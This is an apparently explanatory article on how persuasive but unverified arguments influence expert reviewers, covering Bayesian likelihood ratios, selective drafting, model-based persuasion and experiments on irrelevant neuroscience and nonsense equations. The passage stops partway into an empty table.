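# How persuasive but unverified arguments sway expert reviewers and decision-makers

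## What an unverified argument is and how experts review one

An unverified argument is one whose key steps or evidence the person judging it has not independently checked. It may be true or false. Much of what experts judge at work is at least partly unverified. A journal referee does not have access to the laboratory where the experiments were done, a doctor giving a second opinion often starts from another doctor's scans, and a panel estimating the chance of an accident in the next ten years must answer before those years have passed. They have to decide based on a text and what they already know.

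Verifying a claim means testing it in a way that does not depend on how well the argument for it is written, such as repeating a measurement or redoing a calculation from the raw data. Rereading the text more slowly usually does not count, because the reader is still relying on the same prose. Without verification, people may believe a fluent or ingenious argument, whether alarming or reassuring, more than its evidence warrants. Experts who have learned to distrust clever arguments can also make the opposite error and reject a good one.

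Suppose a company wants to put an automated control system into service and submits a forty-page technical report arguing that the system is safe. The report contains a design description, test results, a calculation that puts dangerous failures below one per million hours of operation, and sixty references. A reviewer has three hours to recommend yes or no, which allows four and a half minutes a page if the reviewer spends no time writing.

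### Convincing, correct and checked

After the three hours, the reviewer may find the report convincing even if the system is unsafe or nobody has checked whether it is safe.

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) distinguish between whether a research output, such as a proof, a reconstructed image or a reported effect, achieves its claimed target and whether people judge it convincing under their evaluation procedure. Observers see only the second, so they can infer that a convincing output is probably true only to the extent that the two tend to occur together. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative AI weakens this link because developers train these systems to produce output that people find plausible, with truth only a by-product. Their paper is mainly theoretical and does not establish how often the link fails in practice. *Responsibilities in the Submission and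 Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), similarly warns reviewers that AI can generate authoritative-sounding output that is incorrect, incomplete or biased.

The gap is much older than AI. Kamitani and Shirakawa's first example is Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that convinced people it could do sums by tapping its hoof. The horse was actually responding to the questioner's unconscious body language.

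Whether an argument has been checked depends on what somebody has done, and the answer can differ from step to step. In the forty-page report, an outside laboratory might have repeated the tests while nobody went through the failure calculation. The reviewer would then be right to rely on the test results but would still have no independent reason to trust the figure of one failure per million hours. Even the laboratory's work is known to the reviewer through a sentence in the report, but the reviewer can confirm that sentence with a phone call, which takes much less work than repeating the tests.

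Checks can go wrong, so a checked claim can still be false. Many claims are also true before anyone checks them. For example, a system may be safe even if its engineers write badly and no one has verified what they say.

Some features of a text, most obviously its references, look like verification but aren't. In *Beware 'persuasive communication devices' when writing and reading scientific articles*, Corneille, Havemann and colleagues (2023) cite estimates that around a quarter of the references in high-impact general science journals do not completely support the statement they are attached to, and that only 12% of citations to findings that failed to replicate mention the failure. If the first rate held for the forty-page report, about fifteen of its sixty references would fall short, and a reviewer with three hours will open a handful at most. Corneille and colleagues list 22 persuasive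 communication devices, including one-sided citation and supplementary material so bulky that nobody reads it closely. They drew up the list by reflecting on their own writing and reading, so it does not show how often each device occurs, and they stress that authors often use these devices without meaning to mislead.

### How expert review works

In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to researchers in the same field. *The Peer Review Process* (Drozdz and Ladomery, 2024) gives two reviewers as the accepted minimum. The reviewers receive the manuscript with its tables, figures and supplementary files. They assess the experimental design, the data as the authors present them, and the novelty and significance of the work, then write a report listing major and minor problems. The editor makes the decision, and under ICMJE guidance a journal does not have to follow its reviewers'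 recommendations, whether favourable or not.

Whether anyone outside the author team re-analyses the data depends on the journal. Some medical editors require an analysis by an independent biostatistician before they accept a trial, while others only ask the authors to state whether third parties can have the data. Reviewers themselves have little time to re-analyse data. *Scientific sinkhole* (LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) surveyed researchers about their reviewing in 2020 and got 308 usable answers. The median first review took four hours, including writing the review and filling in the journal's forms, and the middle half of answers fell between three and six hours. Older surveys collected in *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel and colleagues, 2021) gave somewhat higher figures, from 5 to 8.5 hours. All of these are people's own estimates, and Aczel and colleagues suspect that people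 overstate how long they work. The three hours in the invented case are short but plausible.

In the survey of 452 professors reported in *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, an engineer in India admitted to not running submitted code because of time pressure. This is only one person's account. Among the professors who had tried to replicate someone else's work, about a third in the United States and about 15% in India said the result held up. These low rates are only limited evidence that the original findings were wrong, because respondents with partial success mostly blamed missing detail in the write-up, and a correct finding can be badly documented. They do show that passing review doesn't guarantee that a result will replicate. Drozdz and Ladomery trace pre-publication review to a journal of 1731 whose editor wanted help selecting articles, not validating them.

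**Clinical second opinion.** A patient who already has a diagnosis or treatment plan asks another doctor, usually in the same specialty, for independent advice. The patient then considers both opinions and decides what to do. The second doctor has an advantage over a journal reviewer because they can examine the patient again and order new tests.

Second opinions vary in how independent they are. Jahanzeb (2026), in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, describes a Dutch interview study of 26 cancer and blood specialists, who avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. Reported rates of disagreement also vary widely. Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, reviewed 33 observational studies. In those that reported on diagnosis, the second doctor confirmed the original in 50–57%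 of cases and changed it in 13–15%. Among 286 patients whose own clinicians had referred them to the Mayo Clinic, the second diagnosis confirmed the original in only 12% and was completely different in 21%, according to Mayo Clinic's *Why second opinions are good for patients*. Clinicians presumably refer the puzzling cases, so the Mayo figures probably don't generalize well to ordinary ones. Further evidence, such as a biopsy or the later course of the disease, is needed to tell whether a changed diagnosis means the first doctor was wrong.

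**Regulatory review** is the most thorough of the four. A company that wants to sell a drug submits its evidence to an agency, whose salaried staff review it over months. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived handbook page on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the process. A medical reviewer who disagrees with the company about which patients to count can retest the effectiveness claim on a different group. If the re-analysis gives a different answer, the medical reviewer will probably pass it to the statistical reviewer for another look. Each reviewer writes up conclusions and a recommendation, and a senior official decides. For some products the FDA also convenes a panel of outside experts, whose advice does not bind it.

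Agencies differ in how much raw data their reviewers get. Companies applying to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) usually submit aggregated data in a format that does not directly allow further analysis, according to the trade article *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*. European regulators can ask for individual patient records, and the EMA ran a pilot to find out what they would gain from analysing them. It later declared the pilot a success. If the company in the invented case were applying to a regulator with such powers, the reviewer could ask for the test logs and recompute the failure rate, but this would take more than three hours.

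In **expert forecasting**, an organiser asks one or more experts for the probability of a future event. The organiser often combines a group's answers by taking the median, and a minister, board or funder decides what to do with the result. Forecasters can check the inputs, such as how often similar events happened before and whether the data in a briefing are right, but they cannot check the forecast itself until the date arrives. It can then be scored simply. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so an expert who gave 90% to something that did not happen scores 0.81, where 0 is perfect. If the question looks decades ahead or concerns an event nobody has ever seen, the score may arrive too late to be useful.

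### Two ways to measure persuasion

When researchers know the right answers, they can measure the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong claims that reviewers accept as right. Suppose reviewers judge a hundred reports like the forty-page one, and the experimenter knows that forty of the systems are unsafe. If the reviewers accept ten of those forty, the false acceptance rate is 25%. People easily confuse this with the share of accepted reports that are wrong. If the reviewers also accept 54 of the sixty safe systems, they have accepted 64 reports, of which ten, or about 16%, are wrong. That share depends on how many systems were unsafe to begin with, while the false acceptance rate describes how reviewers treat the unsafe ones.

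The false acceptance rate should be reported with the false rejection rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but blocks all sixty safe systems. In the example, the reviewers wrongly rejected six of the sixty, or 10%. A procedure that lowers the 25% false acceptance rate by raising the false rejection rate may do more harm than good, depending on how serious each kind of mistake is.

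To get known answers, experimenters can insert flaws into a sound document and count how many of them reviewers find (a planted-error study), use problems with a settled solution, or use forgeries. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite a forgery experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which reviewers who did not know the source took 32% of abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones. This is a false acceptance rate for the claim "this abstract is genuine". The reviewers were not asked whether the science was sound, and a real abstract can report a bad study. Planted flaws are limited to those the experimenter thought of, but a real safety report may contain a mistake that nobody has thought of.

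When no answer is known, researchers measure belief shift, the change in a person's stated opinion or probability after reading an argument. If the reviewer put the chance that the system is safe at 50% before reading the report and at 80% afterwards, the belief shift is 30 percentage points. This measure is useful because it works for any question, including ones that will stay open for decades.

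Belief shift alone does not show that anyone was misled. If the report contains test results the reviewer had not seen, it is sensible to move towards "safe", and staying at 50% would mean ignoring those results. How far to move depends on how much more likely such a report would be if the system were safe than if it were not. A reviewer can move by the right amount and still be wrong, because honest and competent testing sometimes misses a fault.

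This problem occurs in drug approvals. A Stanford-led team looked at 22 applications that the FDA first rejected for insufficient evidence of effectiveness and later approved. HealthDay's *Precedent Needed for FDA Approval Decisions When Evidence Lacking* (2021) reports that seven of these approvals rested on new interpretations of the original evidence, with no new evidence. The team also saw decisions change when a different division took over the drug, according to Endpoints News' *When efficacy is borderline*, and in two cases the balance shifted after the applicant reminded the agency of its own past decisions. These cases don't establish whether the FDA's first or final decisions were right. The companies may simply have been persuasive, but the first reading of the data may also have been mistaken, and a reminder about precedent may have corrected an inconsistency.

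An experimenter can learn more from belief shift by comparing two groups, one given the sound forty-page report and the other given a copy with a broken failure calculation. If both groups move 30 points, their movement does not depend on whether the calculation works, which is a concern even if nobody knows whether the system is safe. It is also a concern if neither group moves, because the reviewers are then ignoring the sound calculation along with the broken one.

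### Lay readers and experts

Many experiments on persuasion use members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit than experts. The results may not carry over to expert reviewers, who could be easier or harder to persuade.

People who cannot judge the substance rely on what they can judge. In an Israeli survey that Greenfield and colleagues include, 91% of patients who had sought a second opinion preferred it to the first, and in another of their studies 41% of patients found the second doctor friendlier. The second doctors may also have been right more often, but friendliness is not evidence of that. Experts have more to judge by. The professors surveyed in *Reproducibility and replicability in research* most often named study design and theoretical basis as signs that a finding is credible, and engineers tended to look for open data and code. These are the signs they said they use, and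 nobody in that survey observed them reading a paper.

An expert also starts with a firmer prior opinion, so the same text should move them less, and knows the usual ways a calculation of this kind goes wrong. But an expert may skim because the material looks familiar, or feel competent slightly beyond their own field. The reviewer of the forty-page report might be a first-rate software engineer who took one statistics course twenty years ago. That person is an expert on the pages about software design but much closer to a lay reader on the failure calculation. To find out how such a reviewer will do, an experimenter has to test people with that mix of knowledge, on documents of that length, under a similar time limit.

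## How much a convincing argument should count as evidence

When the reviewer of the forty-page report finds it convincing, the right size of belief shift depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often reports on safe systems strike this reviewer as convincing divided by how often reports on unsafe ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief after an observation, multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio:

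odds after reading = odds before reading × P(convincing if true) / P(convincing if false)

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a belief of 25% is odds of 1 to 3.

### How often false claims look convincing

If 100 of 1,000 claims are true, a reader who knows nothing else about a claim should give it a 10% chance of being true, which is the prior. Suppose this reader finds 90% of the true claims convincing and 30% of the false ones. That makes 90 true claims and 270 false ones, so finding a claim convincing should raise the reader's belief in it to 90 in 360, or 25%. If the reader instead finds 80% of the false claims convincing, the convincing claims include 720 false ones, and belief should rise only to 90 in 810, or about 11%.

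| False claims that look convincing | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a convincing argument | Belief after an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 67% | 1% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% | 2% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 11% | 5% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row the reader learns nothing from either reaction.

The top number of the ratio can't rise much, because competent people can usually make a true claim look convincing already. Raising it from 90% to 100% would lift belief from 25% to just 27%, while halving the bottom number, the 30% for false claims, would lift belief to 40%. Kamitani and Shirakawa build their case on this asymmetry. They argue that once false claims look convincing as often as true ones, convincing cases no longer move readers from their prior, however many they see. The share of a field's published findings that are true would then be no higher than the share of true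 hypotheses researchers started with.

They also explain why people tend to guess the bottom number of the likelihood ratio far too low. An observer compares a convincing result with everything that could have come out instead. In their example, the observer imagines a million possible outputs and puts the odds of a chance hit at one in a million, but the system produces a convincing output one time in fifty even when there is nothing behind it. If genuine results look convincing 90% of the time, the observer thinks the likelihood ratio is 900,000 when it is 45, a gap they call phantom evidence. The same thing happens with the forty-page report. An experienced report writer produces coherent reports nearly every time, whether or not the system is safe, but coherence seems hard to achieve by luck because almost no random string of words makes a coherent safety argument.

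Kamitani and Shirakawa take their worked example from their own field, the reconstruction of images a person has seen from recordings of brain activity. Modern image generators make realistic pictures from almost any input. Suppose a genuine reconstruction, one that draws on the brain signal, looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, so a realistic picture raises a 10% prior that the reconstruction is genuine to only 10.5%. A different test of the same pictures is whether they let someone pick the true image out of a hundred candidates. If a genuine reconstruction passes this test 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 90, and a pass raises the same prior to 91%.

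These rates are illustrative, and this kind of test can also give misleading results. In a reanalysis of another group's study, Kamitani and Shirakawa's team found that reconstructions scored about 75% on a two-way identification test, where guessing gives 50%, but a separate measure of resemblance was close to chance. The test used the same image features that the reconstruction method was built to match. Kamitani and Shirakawa note that the reanalysis is a preprint under review and that they are among its authors, so it isn't independent support for their framework.

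### Why polishing a text adds no evidence

The facts about the system in the forty-page report come from the test runs. Engineers record the runs, somebody turns the records into a report, and the reviewer forms a judgement from the report. Kamitani and Shirakawa apply the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, to chains like this one. If each stage depends only on the stage before it, no stage can hold more information about the original fact than the previous one. An editor who has only the draft can improve every sentence without learning anything about the system that the test logs did not contain.

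Editing can still stop information from getting lost. If the draft describes a good test so badly that the reviewer misreads it, a clearer version lets the reviewer recover what was in the logs. The theorem no longer applies when new information enters from outside the chain, for example when the editor telephones the laboratory and adds a result.

Polishing can even make a convincing text less informative. Suppose every advocate hires the same good editor, and the share of false claims that look convincing rises from 30% to 80%. The share of true claims that look convincing can rise by at most ten points, because it started at 90%. A reader who finds an argument convincing should now believe it at about 11% instead of 25%, even if its author is honest. Before everyone had an editor, good writing may have been some evidence of care, if it was mostly careful people who took the trouble to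 write well. Kamitani and Shirakawa think science could rely on persuasive work because persuading was hard.

Readers also respond to details that carry no evidence. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which one of two states was true and participants knew how likely each signal was under either state. Some signals were equally likely under both (a likelihood ratio of 1), so under Bayes' rule they should not have changed anyone's beliefs. Participants often revised their beliefs anyway, in a way consistent with treating the two states as equally likely. This happened most when the uninformative signals were clues in a story, and less in an abstract problem about drawing from urns. It almost disappeared when messages saying there was no information replaced the clues in the same story.

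If this carries over to reviewers, padding would move the chance they give a claim towards 50%, whether they started at 10% or 90%, so it would help whichever side is behind. In simulations, Albertazzi and colleagues found that such revisions made beliefs less accurate and delayed decisions, and they note that a communicator could exploit this without lying. Their task stated the probabilities, which a reviewer of a real safety report does not have, so the size of the effect on such reviewers is unknown.

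Kamitani and Shirakawa name several places where their own framework weakens:

- Where checking is cheap, as with a proof that a computer can verify or a prediction about fresh data, a false claim rarely passes, so passing is strong evidence.
- The top number is not always close to 100%. Small studies in psychology and neuroscience often miss real effects, and a demanding test rejects some true claims along with the false ones. They therefore advise choosing the test with the highest ratio overall.
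- "False" covers many cases. A claim can be false because of fraud or because of an honest confusion, and false claims of each kind may look convincing at a different rate. Any single figure for the bottom number depends on which cases the analyst included.
- In some sciences nobody can build a good negative control, a run of the same procedure where the effect is known to be absent, and then the bottom number stays a guess.

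They also say that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference. Of these limits, the one about what "false" covers matters most for expert review, because a referee has no list of the ways a manuscript could be wrong.

### Showing the best of several arguments

The figures so far assume that the advocate wrote only one argument. An advocate can also write five and submit the most convincing. If each draft for a false claim has an independent 30% chance of looking convincing, at least one of the five will look convincing about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). For a true claim, at least one almost always will. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 3 to 1.2, and a convincing argument raises belief in the claim from 10% to only about 12%.

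If an advocate writes five drafts and submits the most convincing one, the reviewer may read exactly the same text as if the advocate had written only one. But the reviewer's evidence is now that at least one of five drafts looked convincing.

The reviewer would learn more from seeing all five independent drafts. If all five were convincing, the combined ratio would be 3⁵, or 243, and belief would reach 96%. If only three were convincing, the two failures would outweigh them and belief would fall to about 6%. When an advocate hides the failures and shows only one convincing draft, belief moves to 12% if the reviewer allows for the selection and to 25% if the reviewer doesn't know about it.

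Kamitani and Shirakawa give the probability that a false claim looks convincing at least once in m independent tries as 1 − (1 − γ)^m, where γ is the probability that it looks convincing on one try. In their example, γ is one in fifty. A single convincing result then has a likelihood ratio of 45, which raises a 10% prior to 83%. If the result is the best of twenty tries, the ratio is about 2.7 and the same prior rises only to 23%. With about 35 tries, a false claim has an even chance of looking convincing at least once. A human author would need months to write 35 versions of a report, but a language model can write them in an afternoon. Training a model on human approval also selects for convincing output to some extent before anyone asks for a draft.

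Drafts by one author from one set of data are seldom independent. In the extreme case, where all five look convincing or none does, picking the best makes no difference and belief stays at 25%, so the 83% is an upper limit. Overlap also makes agreement between drafts weaker evidence, so the 96% for five convincing drafts falls too. Kamitani and Shirakawa show that when results have a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred or even a thousand of them provide no more evidence than about ten independent ones. A long appendix of successful cases from the same system and the same analysis therefore adds much less evidence than its length suggests.

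It's hard to know how many drafts there were, because an author can discard an idea without recording it. Kamitani and Shirakawa concede that there is no unique way to count the possible analyses. They ask authors to record the analyses they ran and the rule they used to choose among them, and they treat any count as a minimum. They also foresee that an author who honestly reports twenty attempts may fare worse in review than a competitor who reports one, unless editors decide not to penalize disclosure.

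### Long chains of steps

An argument can also mislead when every step looks fine. If an argument has ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With twenty steps, it is about 36%. A reader who accepts each step may still feel about 95% sure of the conclusion.

When steps depend on each other, the product rule requires the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones hold. Suppose all ten steps in the failure calculation rely on one set of sensors. The sensors have a 96% chance of being properly calibrated. If they are, each step has a 99% chance of holding, and if they are not, all ten fail. Each step taken alone still has about a 95% chance of holding, but the chance that all ten hold is now about 87%. If the steps always held or failed together, that chance would be 95%. If no two steps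 ever failed together, it would be 50%, the lowest possible for ten steps at 95%.

A sceptic can carelessly misuse the same arithmetic by splitting each of the ten steps in two and giving each half 95%. This lowers the total from 60% to 36%, although the argument hasn't changed. Each half should have had about 97.5%. The conclusion can also be true even if a step fails. If there is a 60% chance that every step holds, and the system would be safe anyway in one in ten of the cases where a step fails, the chance that the system is safe is 64%. Multiplying makes most sense when the conclusion needs every step, as with a detailed scenario about the future, where each added detail can only lower the probability of the whole.

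### Fitting an interpretation to known data

Reviewers often already have the data, and the advocate supplies a way of interpreting it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study this case mathematically in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their theory, the persuader cannot change or hide the data, only propose a model, which specifies how likely such data would be in each possible state of the world. The receiver adopts either the proposed model or a default one, whichever makes the data more probable given the receiver's prior, and then updates by Bayes' rule.

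Their main example is an investor looking at an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. In truth, all five had the same chance of success. An investor who assumes this, and who began by treating every success rate as equally likely, should expect the sixth company to succeed with probability 57%. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies count, which raises the forecast to 80%. The sequence of two failures followed by three successes has a probability of 1.7% under the true model and 8.3% under the entrepreneur's. Because the wrong model makes the sequence five times as likely, the investor adopts it.

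The same numbers apply to a safety report with five test runs. The company can say its engineers fixed the fault after the second failure. If the three successes came first and the two failures last, a critic could say the system has started to deteriorate and only the last two runs count, which would lower the forecast chance of success on the next run from 57% to 25%. Either account might be true, but the order of the results can't show whether it is. The reviewer would do better to look for a repair record.

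The investor's comparison ignores that the entrepreneur chose where to put the break after seeing the results. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a standard correction for a winner picked from a group, which is to use the group's average fit. Averaged over the four possible breaks, the data have a probability of about 3.8%, so the advantage over the true model shrinks from 5 times to 2.3 times. The investor should also ask how often entrepreneurs change in this way.

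A persuader cannot change beliefs with a model under which the data were certain to occur, because such data don't favor one state of the world over another. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if a model multiplies the receiver's belief in some state by a given factor, the probability it gives the data can be at most one divided by that factor. A model that raises a belief from 10% to certainty can therefore give the data a probability of at most 10%.

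In one example, Pat thinks 20% of managed funds are good and is considering one that did well last year. Pat will invest if the chance that this fund is good reaches 50%. On Pat's own reading, last year's result had a 35% chance of happening, and the fund now has a 43% chance of being good. If the broker claims that only good funds do well, the result had just a 20% chance, which is less than on Pat's own reading, so Pat rejects the story. If the broker instead says that good funds always do well and bad ones do so 18.75% of the time, the story explains the data as well as Pat's own reading does. Pat's estimate rises to 57%, and Pat invests. If Pat had started at 10%, no story would have persuaded Pat to invest. It is therefore hard to mislead a reviewer in this way if they have a firm prior and already have a good explanation of the data, but much easier to mislead someone puzzled by noisy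 data. More noisy data can make this worse by giving the persuader more to interpret.

The persuader may not need to know the data. Aina's *Tailored Stories* extends the theory to a persuader who supplies interpretations in advance for whatever the receiver may later observe. For example, a company could tell a regulator before a trial that few alarms will mean the system is safe and that many will mean the monitoring works.

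Competition between persuaders does not reliably help their audience. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, each rival gains by offering a story that fits the data better, which favours accounts under which everything that happened was bound to happen. The audience then learns almost nothing and stays near its prior, even if the data were informative. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result by letting persuaders reveal additional variables that permanently refute a false causal story. If, for every false link, someone eventually benefits from exposing it, the audience ends up with the true model. The results differ because they depend on whether rivals can refute a story or only offer one that fits better. A referee who has only the manuscript is usually in the position Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe.

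The receivers in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model are naive in ways experts may not be. They never think of a model themselves, and they ignore the persuader's motives and freedom to choose a story after seeing the data. A good statistician reading a failure calculation would think of rival explanations unprompted, but a software engineer might not. When Schwartzstein and Sunderam relax some of these assumptions, by letting receivers distrust biased persuaders or average over several models, they report that the main results remain qualitatively similar. They also note that a persuader can do good. A patient who cannot read a test result learns something from a doctor's interpretation, even a slanted one.

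### Refusing to act on clever arguments

If false arguments look as good as true ones to a given reader, the reader gains nothing by weighing them. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) uses the title phrase to mean refusing to act on arguments one cannot assess. The essay opens with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it is unwelcome. Alexander thinks the lack of this skill often protects people. He had read books proposing wild revisions of ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing too, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He decided that he could not tell good arguments from bad in this field and that he should stay with the mainstream historians whatever anyone said to him.

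Alexander's experience with ancient history corresponds to the bottom row of the table above, where his policy follows Bayes' rule exactly. The policy is a mistake in the 30% row, where a convincing argument should take the reader from 10% to 25%. Whether 25% is enough to act on depends on the stakes. Acting on every convincing argument in that row means being right 90 times and wrong 270 times, which is worthwhile if a right decision gains more than three times what a wrong one loses. In the 80% row, the gain has to be eight times as large as the loss. If a critic argues that a control system can kill people, and a pause would take a week, it would be reckless to refuse to consider the argument at 25%.

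An advocate who knows this can claim higher stakes, and that claim is usually part of the unverified argument. So some of Alexander's caution is sensible even when the possible harm sounds enormous.

The refusal also protects whatever people already believe or do. A reader who ignores all clever arguments will ignore a warning that a system already in service is dangerous, as well as a sound case that a system not yet in service is safe. Alexander accepts part of this objection, saying he is glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because they are the ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. His policy works best for a reader outside the field, provided somebody inside it is still reading the arguments.

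A reviewer can also check a clever argument without believing it. In the 30% row, one in four convincing claims is true, compared with one in ten claims overall. A reviewer with time for ten checks would therefore find two or three true claims on average by checking convincing ones, and one by picking at random. In the bottom row, choosing convincing claims doesn't improve the odds, so the reviewer needs another way to decide what to check.

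Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, looks at the style of reasoning instead of the reader. The post *[Linkpost] Galaxy brain resistance* quotes his definition, which is that a style has high galaxy brain resistance if it is hard to abuse it to argue for whatever one had already decided for other reasons. He compares this to falsifiability in science and writes that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing". In terms of the likelihood ratio, a style with low resistance makes false claims look convincing about as often as true ones. Since some styles are harder to abuse than others, a reader can be persuaded by a repeated measurement while distrusting a long story about indirect benefits.

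In the post, Buterin takes his examples from AI, effective altruism and cryptocurrency. He recommends holding fixed principles that override slick reasoning and avoiding incentives that would distort one's judgement. Among other things, he advises would-be AI safety researchers not to work for a company that speeds up progress in frontier, fully autonomous AI.

Arguments in styles that are easy to abuse can still reach true conclusions. People selling things often say "this time is different", and Schwartzstein and Sunderam's entrepreneur says it falsely, but engineers do sometimes fix the fault that caused earlier failures. The style shows only that the argument adds little evidence, so the claim remains about as likely as it was before. Following fixed principles can cause similar mistakes. A rule against putting any system into service without an outside test will stop many bad systems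 and occasionally delay a good one that people need urgently. Neither Alexander nor Buterin reports how many sound arguments their advice would have blocked, so readers can't estimate the harm from the essays alone.

The charge of galaxy-brained reasoning is easy to abuse, because a critic can level it at almost any complicated argument. Buterin's definition suggests a fair test, which is whether the critic can use the same style of reasoning and the same facts to argue just as convincingly for the opposite conclusion. If so, the original argument deserves little weight. If the critic tries hard and fails, the reviewer has some reason to take the argument more seriously than before.

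## How style, length and technical decoration change experts' ratings

A feature that is equally common in sound and unsound arguments should not change what a reader believes. Researchers can create such a feature by adding irrelevant material, such as a sentence about brain scans or 500 words of repetition, to a random half of a set of texts. If that half gets higher ratings than the rest, the added material is the likely cause. Several groups have run such experiments on readers with relevant degrees or jobs.

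### From easy reading to belief

Processing fluency is how easy a text is to read and understand. Psychologists have proposed that readers feel this ease without noticing its source and treat it as a sign that the content is right. A reviewer who easily follows the failure calculation in the forty-page report may conclude that the calculation is sound, even though short sentences and a tidy table made it easy to follow. This inference has some basis as long as good writing is still some evidence of care.

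Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, review evidence that people's sense of having understood something often doesn't match the accuracy of the explanation. People prefer explanations that are longer, name more causes, or add an empty label for the phenomenon.

Technical decoration probably works differently, because equations and jargon usually make a text harder to read, which would lower ratings if ease of reading were all that mattered. One proposal is that readers give a text some of the prestige of the science it mentions. Another is that people like explanations that refer to a more basic science, such as a biological explanation that mentions chemistry. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor describe an earlier experiment in which irrelevant references to a more basic science raised ratings across the sciences, with a somewhat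 larger effect when neuroscience was added to psychology.

The experiments on experts recorded ratings but did not measure how easy the texts felt to read, so they can show that an addition to a text changed the ratings but not why.

### Neuroscience that explains nothing

In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues wrote a good and a bad explanation for each of 18 psychological phenomena. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans link the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This remark doesn't explain why knowing a fact would distort a guess about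 other people, though it sounds like a cause.

Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to 3, and *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. All groups preferred the good explanations. The added neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class, but not among 48 neuroscience experts, who found the good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it. Taking a class in the subject apparently wasn't enough to prevent the effect, though 22 students is a small sample.

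Scurich and Shniderman (2014) reported in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that attempts to replicate this finding had been mixed or unsuccessful. So had attempts to replicate a second well-known result, in which undergraduates found a study more credible when its summary came with a brain image than with a bar graph. The effect of neuroscience text has since held up better. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor cite two direct replications, and Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but statistically clear effect on laypeople.

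Väth and colleagues also ran two studies. In the first, 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge between 2008 and 2022. The good explanation received the highest average rating without the neuroscience and the second highest with it. (The paper gives two conflicting sets of classroom averages, but both have this order.) Results varied a lot between year groups, some of which had only about 50 students, and the pattern settled only after about 400 ratings. Small replications could therefore succeed or fail by chance.

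The second study was online and preregistered, meaning the researchers had published their plan beforehand. They hoped for 1,000 participants, stopped at 584 for lack of time, and analysed the 430 who had given at least one rating. These participants each chose one of six levels to describe their expertise, from no high school diploma to neuroscience postdoc or professor. Eighty-four had at least a PhD in neuroscience or a related field. Each participant rated up to four explanations, one for each combination of quality (good or bad) and neuroscience (with or without).

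The added neuroscience raised ratings most among people with the least expertise. In the fitted model, it raised ratings from people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma about as much as replacing a circular explanation with a real one did. The increase shrinks as expertise grows and disappears somewhere between a science degree and a neuroscience PhD. For working neuroscientists, the model predicts that the added neuroscience lowers ratings.

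In 2008, adding neuroscience mainly raised the ratings of bad explanations, while in 2024 Väth and colleagues found no reliable difference between its effects on good and bad ones. Experts in 2008 rated bad explanations about the same with or without neuroscience, but experts in 2024 rated them lower with it.

Experts were not detectably better than other participants at telling good explanations from circular ones. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, a small gap on a seven-point scale. Some experts gave a circular explanation two or three points out of three. In an earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues, which Väth and colleagues cite, experts separated the two much more clearly, rating good explanations 1.53 and circular ones −0.66 on average, so the 2024 result may partly reflect having only 84 experts. Ratings also depended heavily on which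 phenomenon was being explained. Average ratings differed among the 18 phenomena by about as much as they differed between good and circular explanations.

Neuroscientists seem to be good at spotting irrelevant neuroscience, but the evidence is mixed on whether they are better at noticing when an explanation explains nothing.

### A nonsense equation

Kimmo Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested this on 200 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree, 12% a PhD and the rest a master's.

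Each participant read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation he had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. Participants scored the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

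| Field of degree | Readers | Average gain from the equation (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
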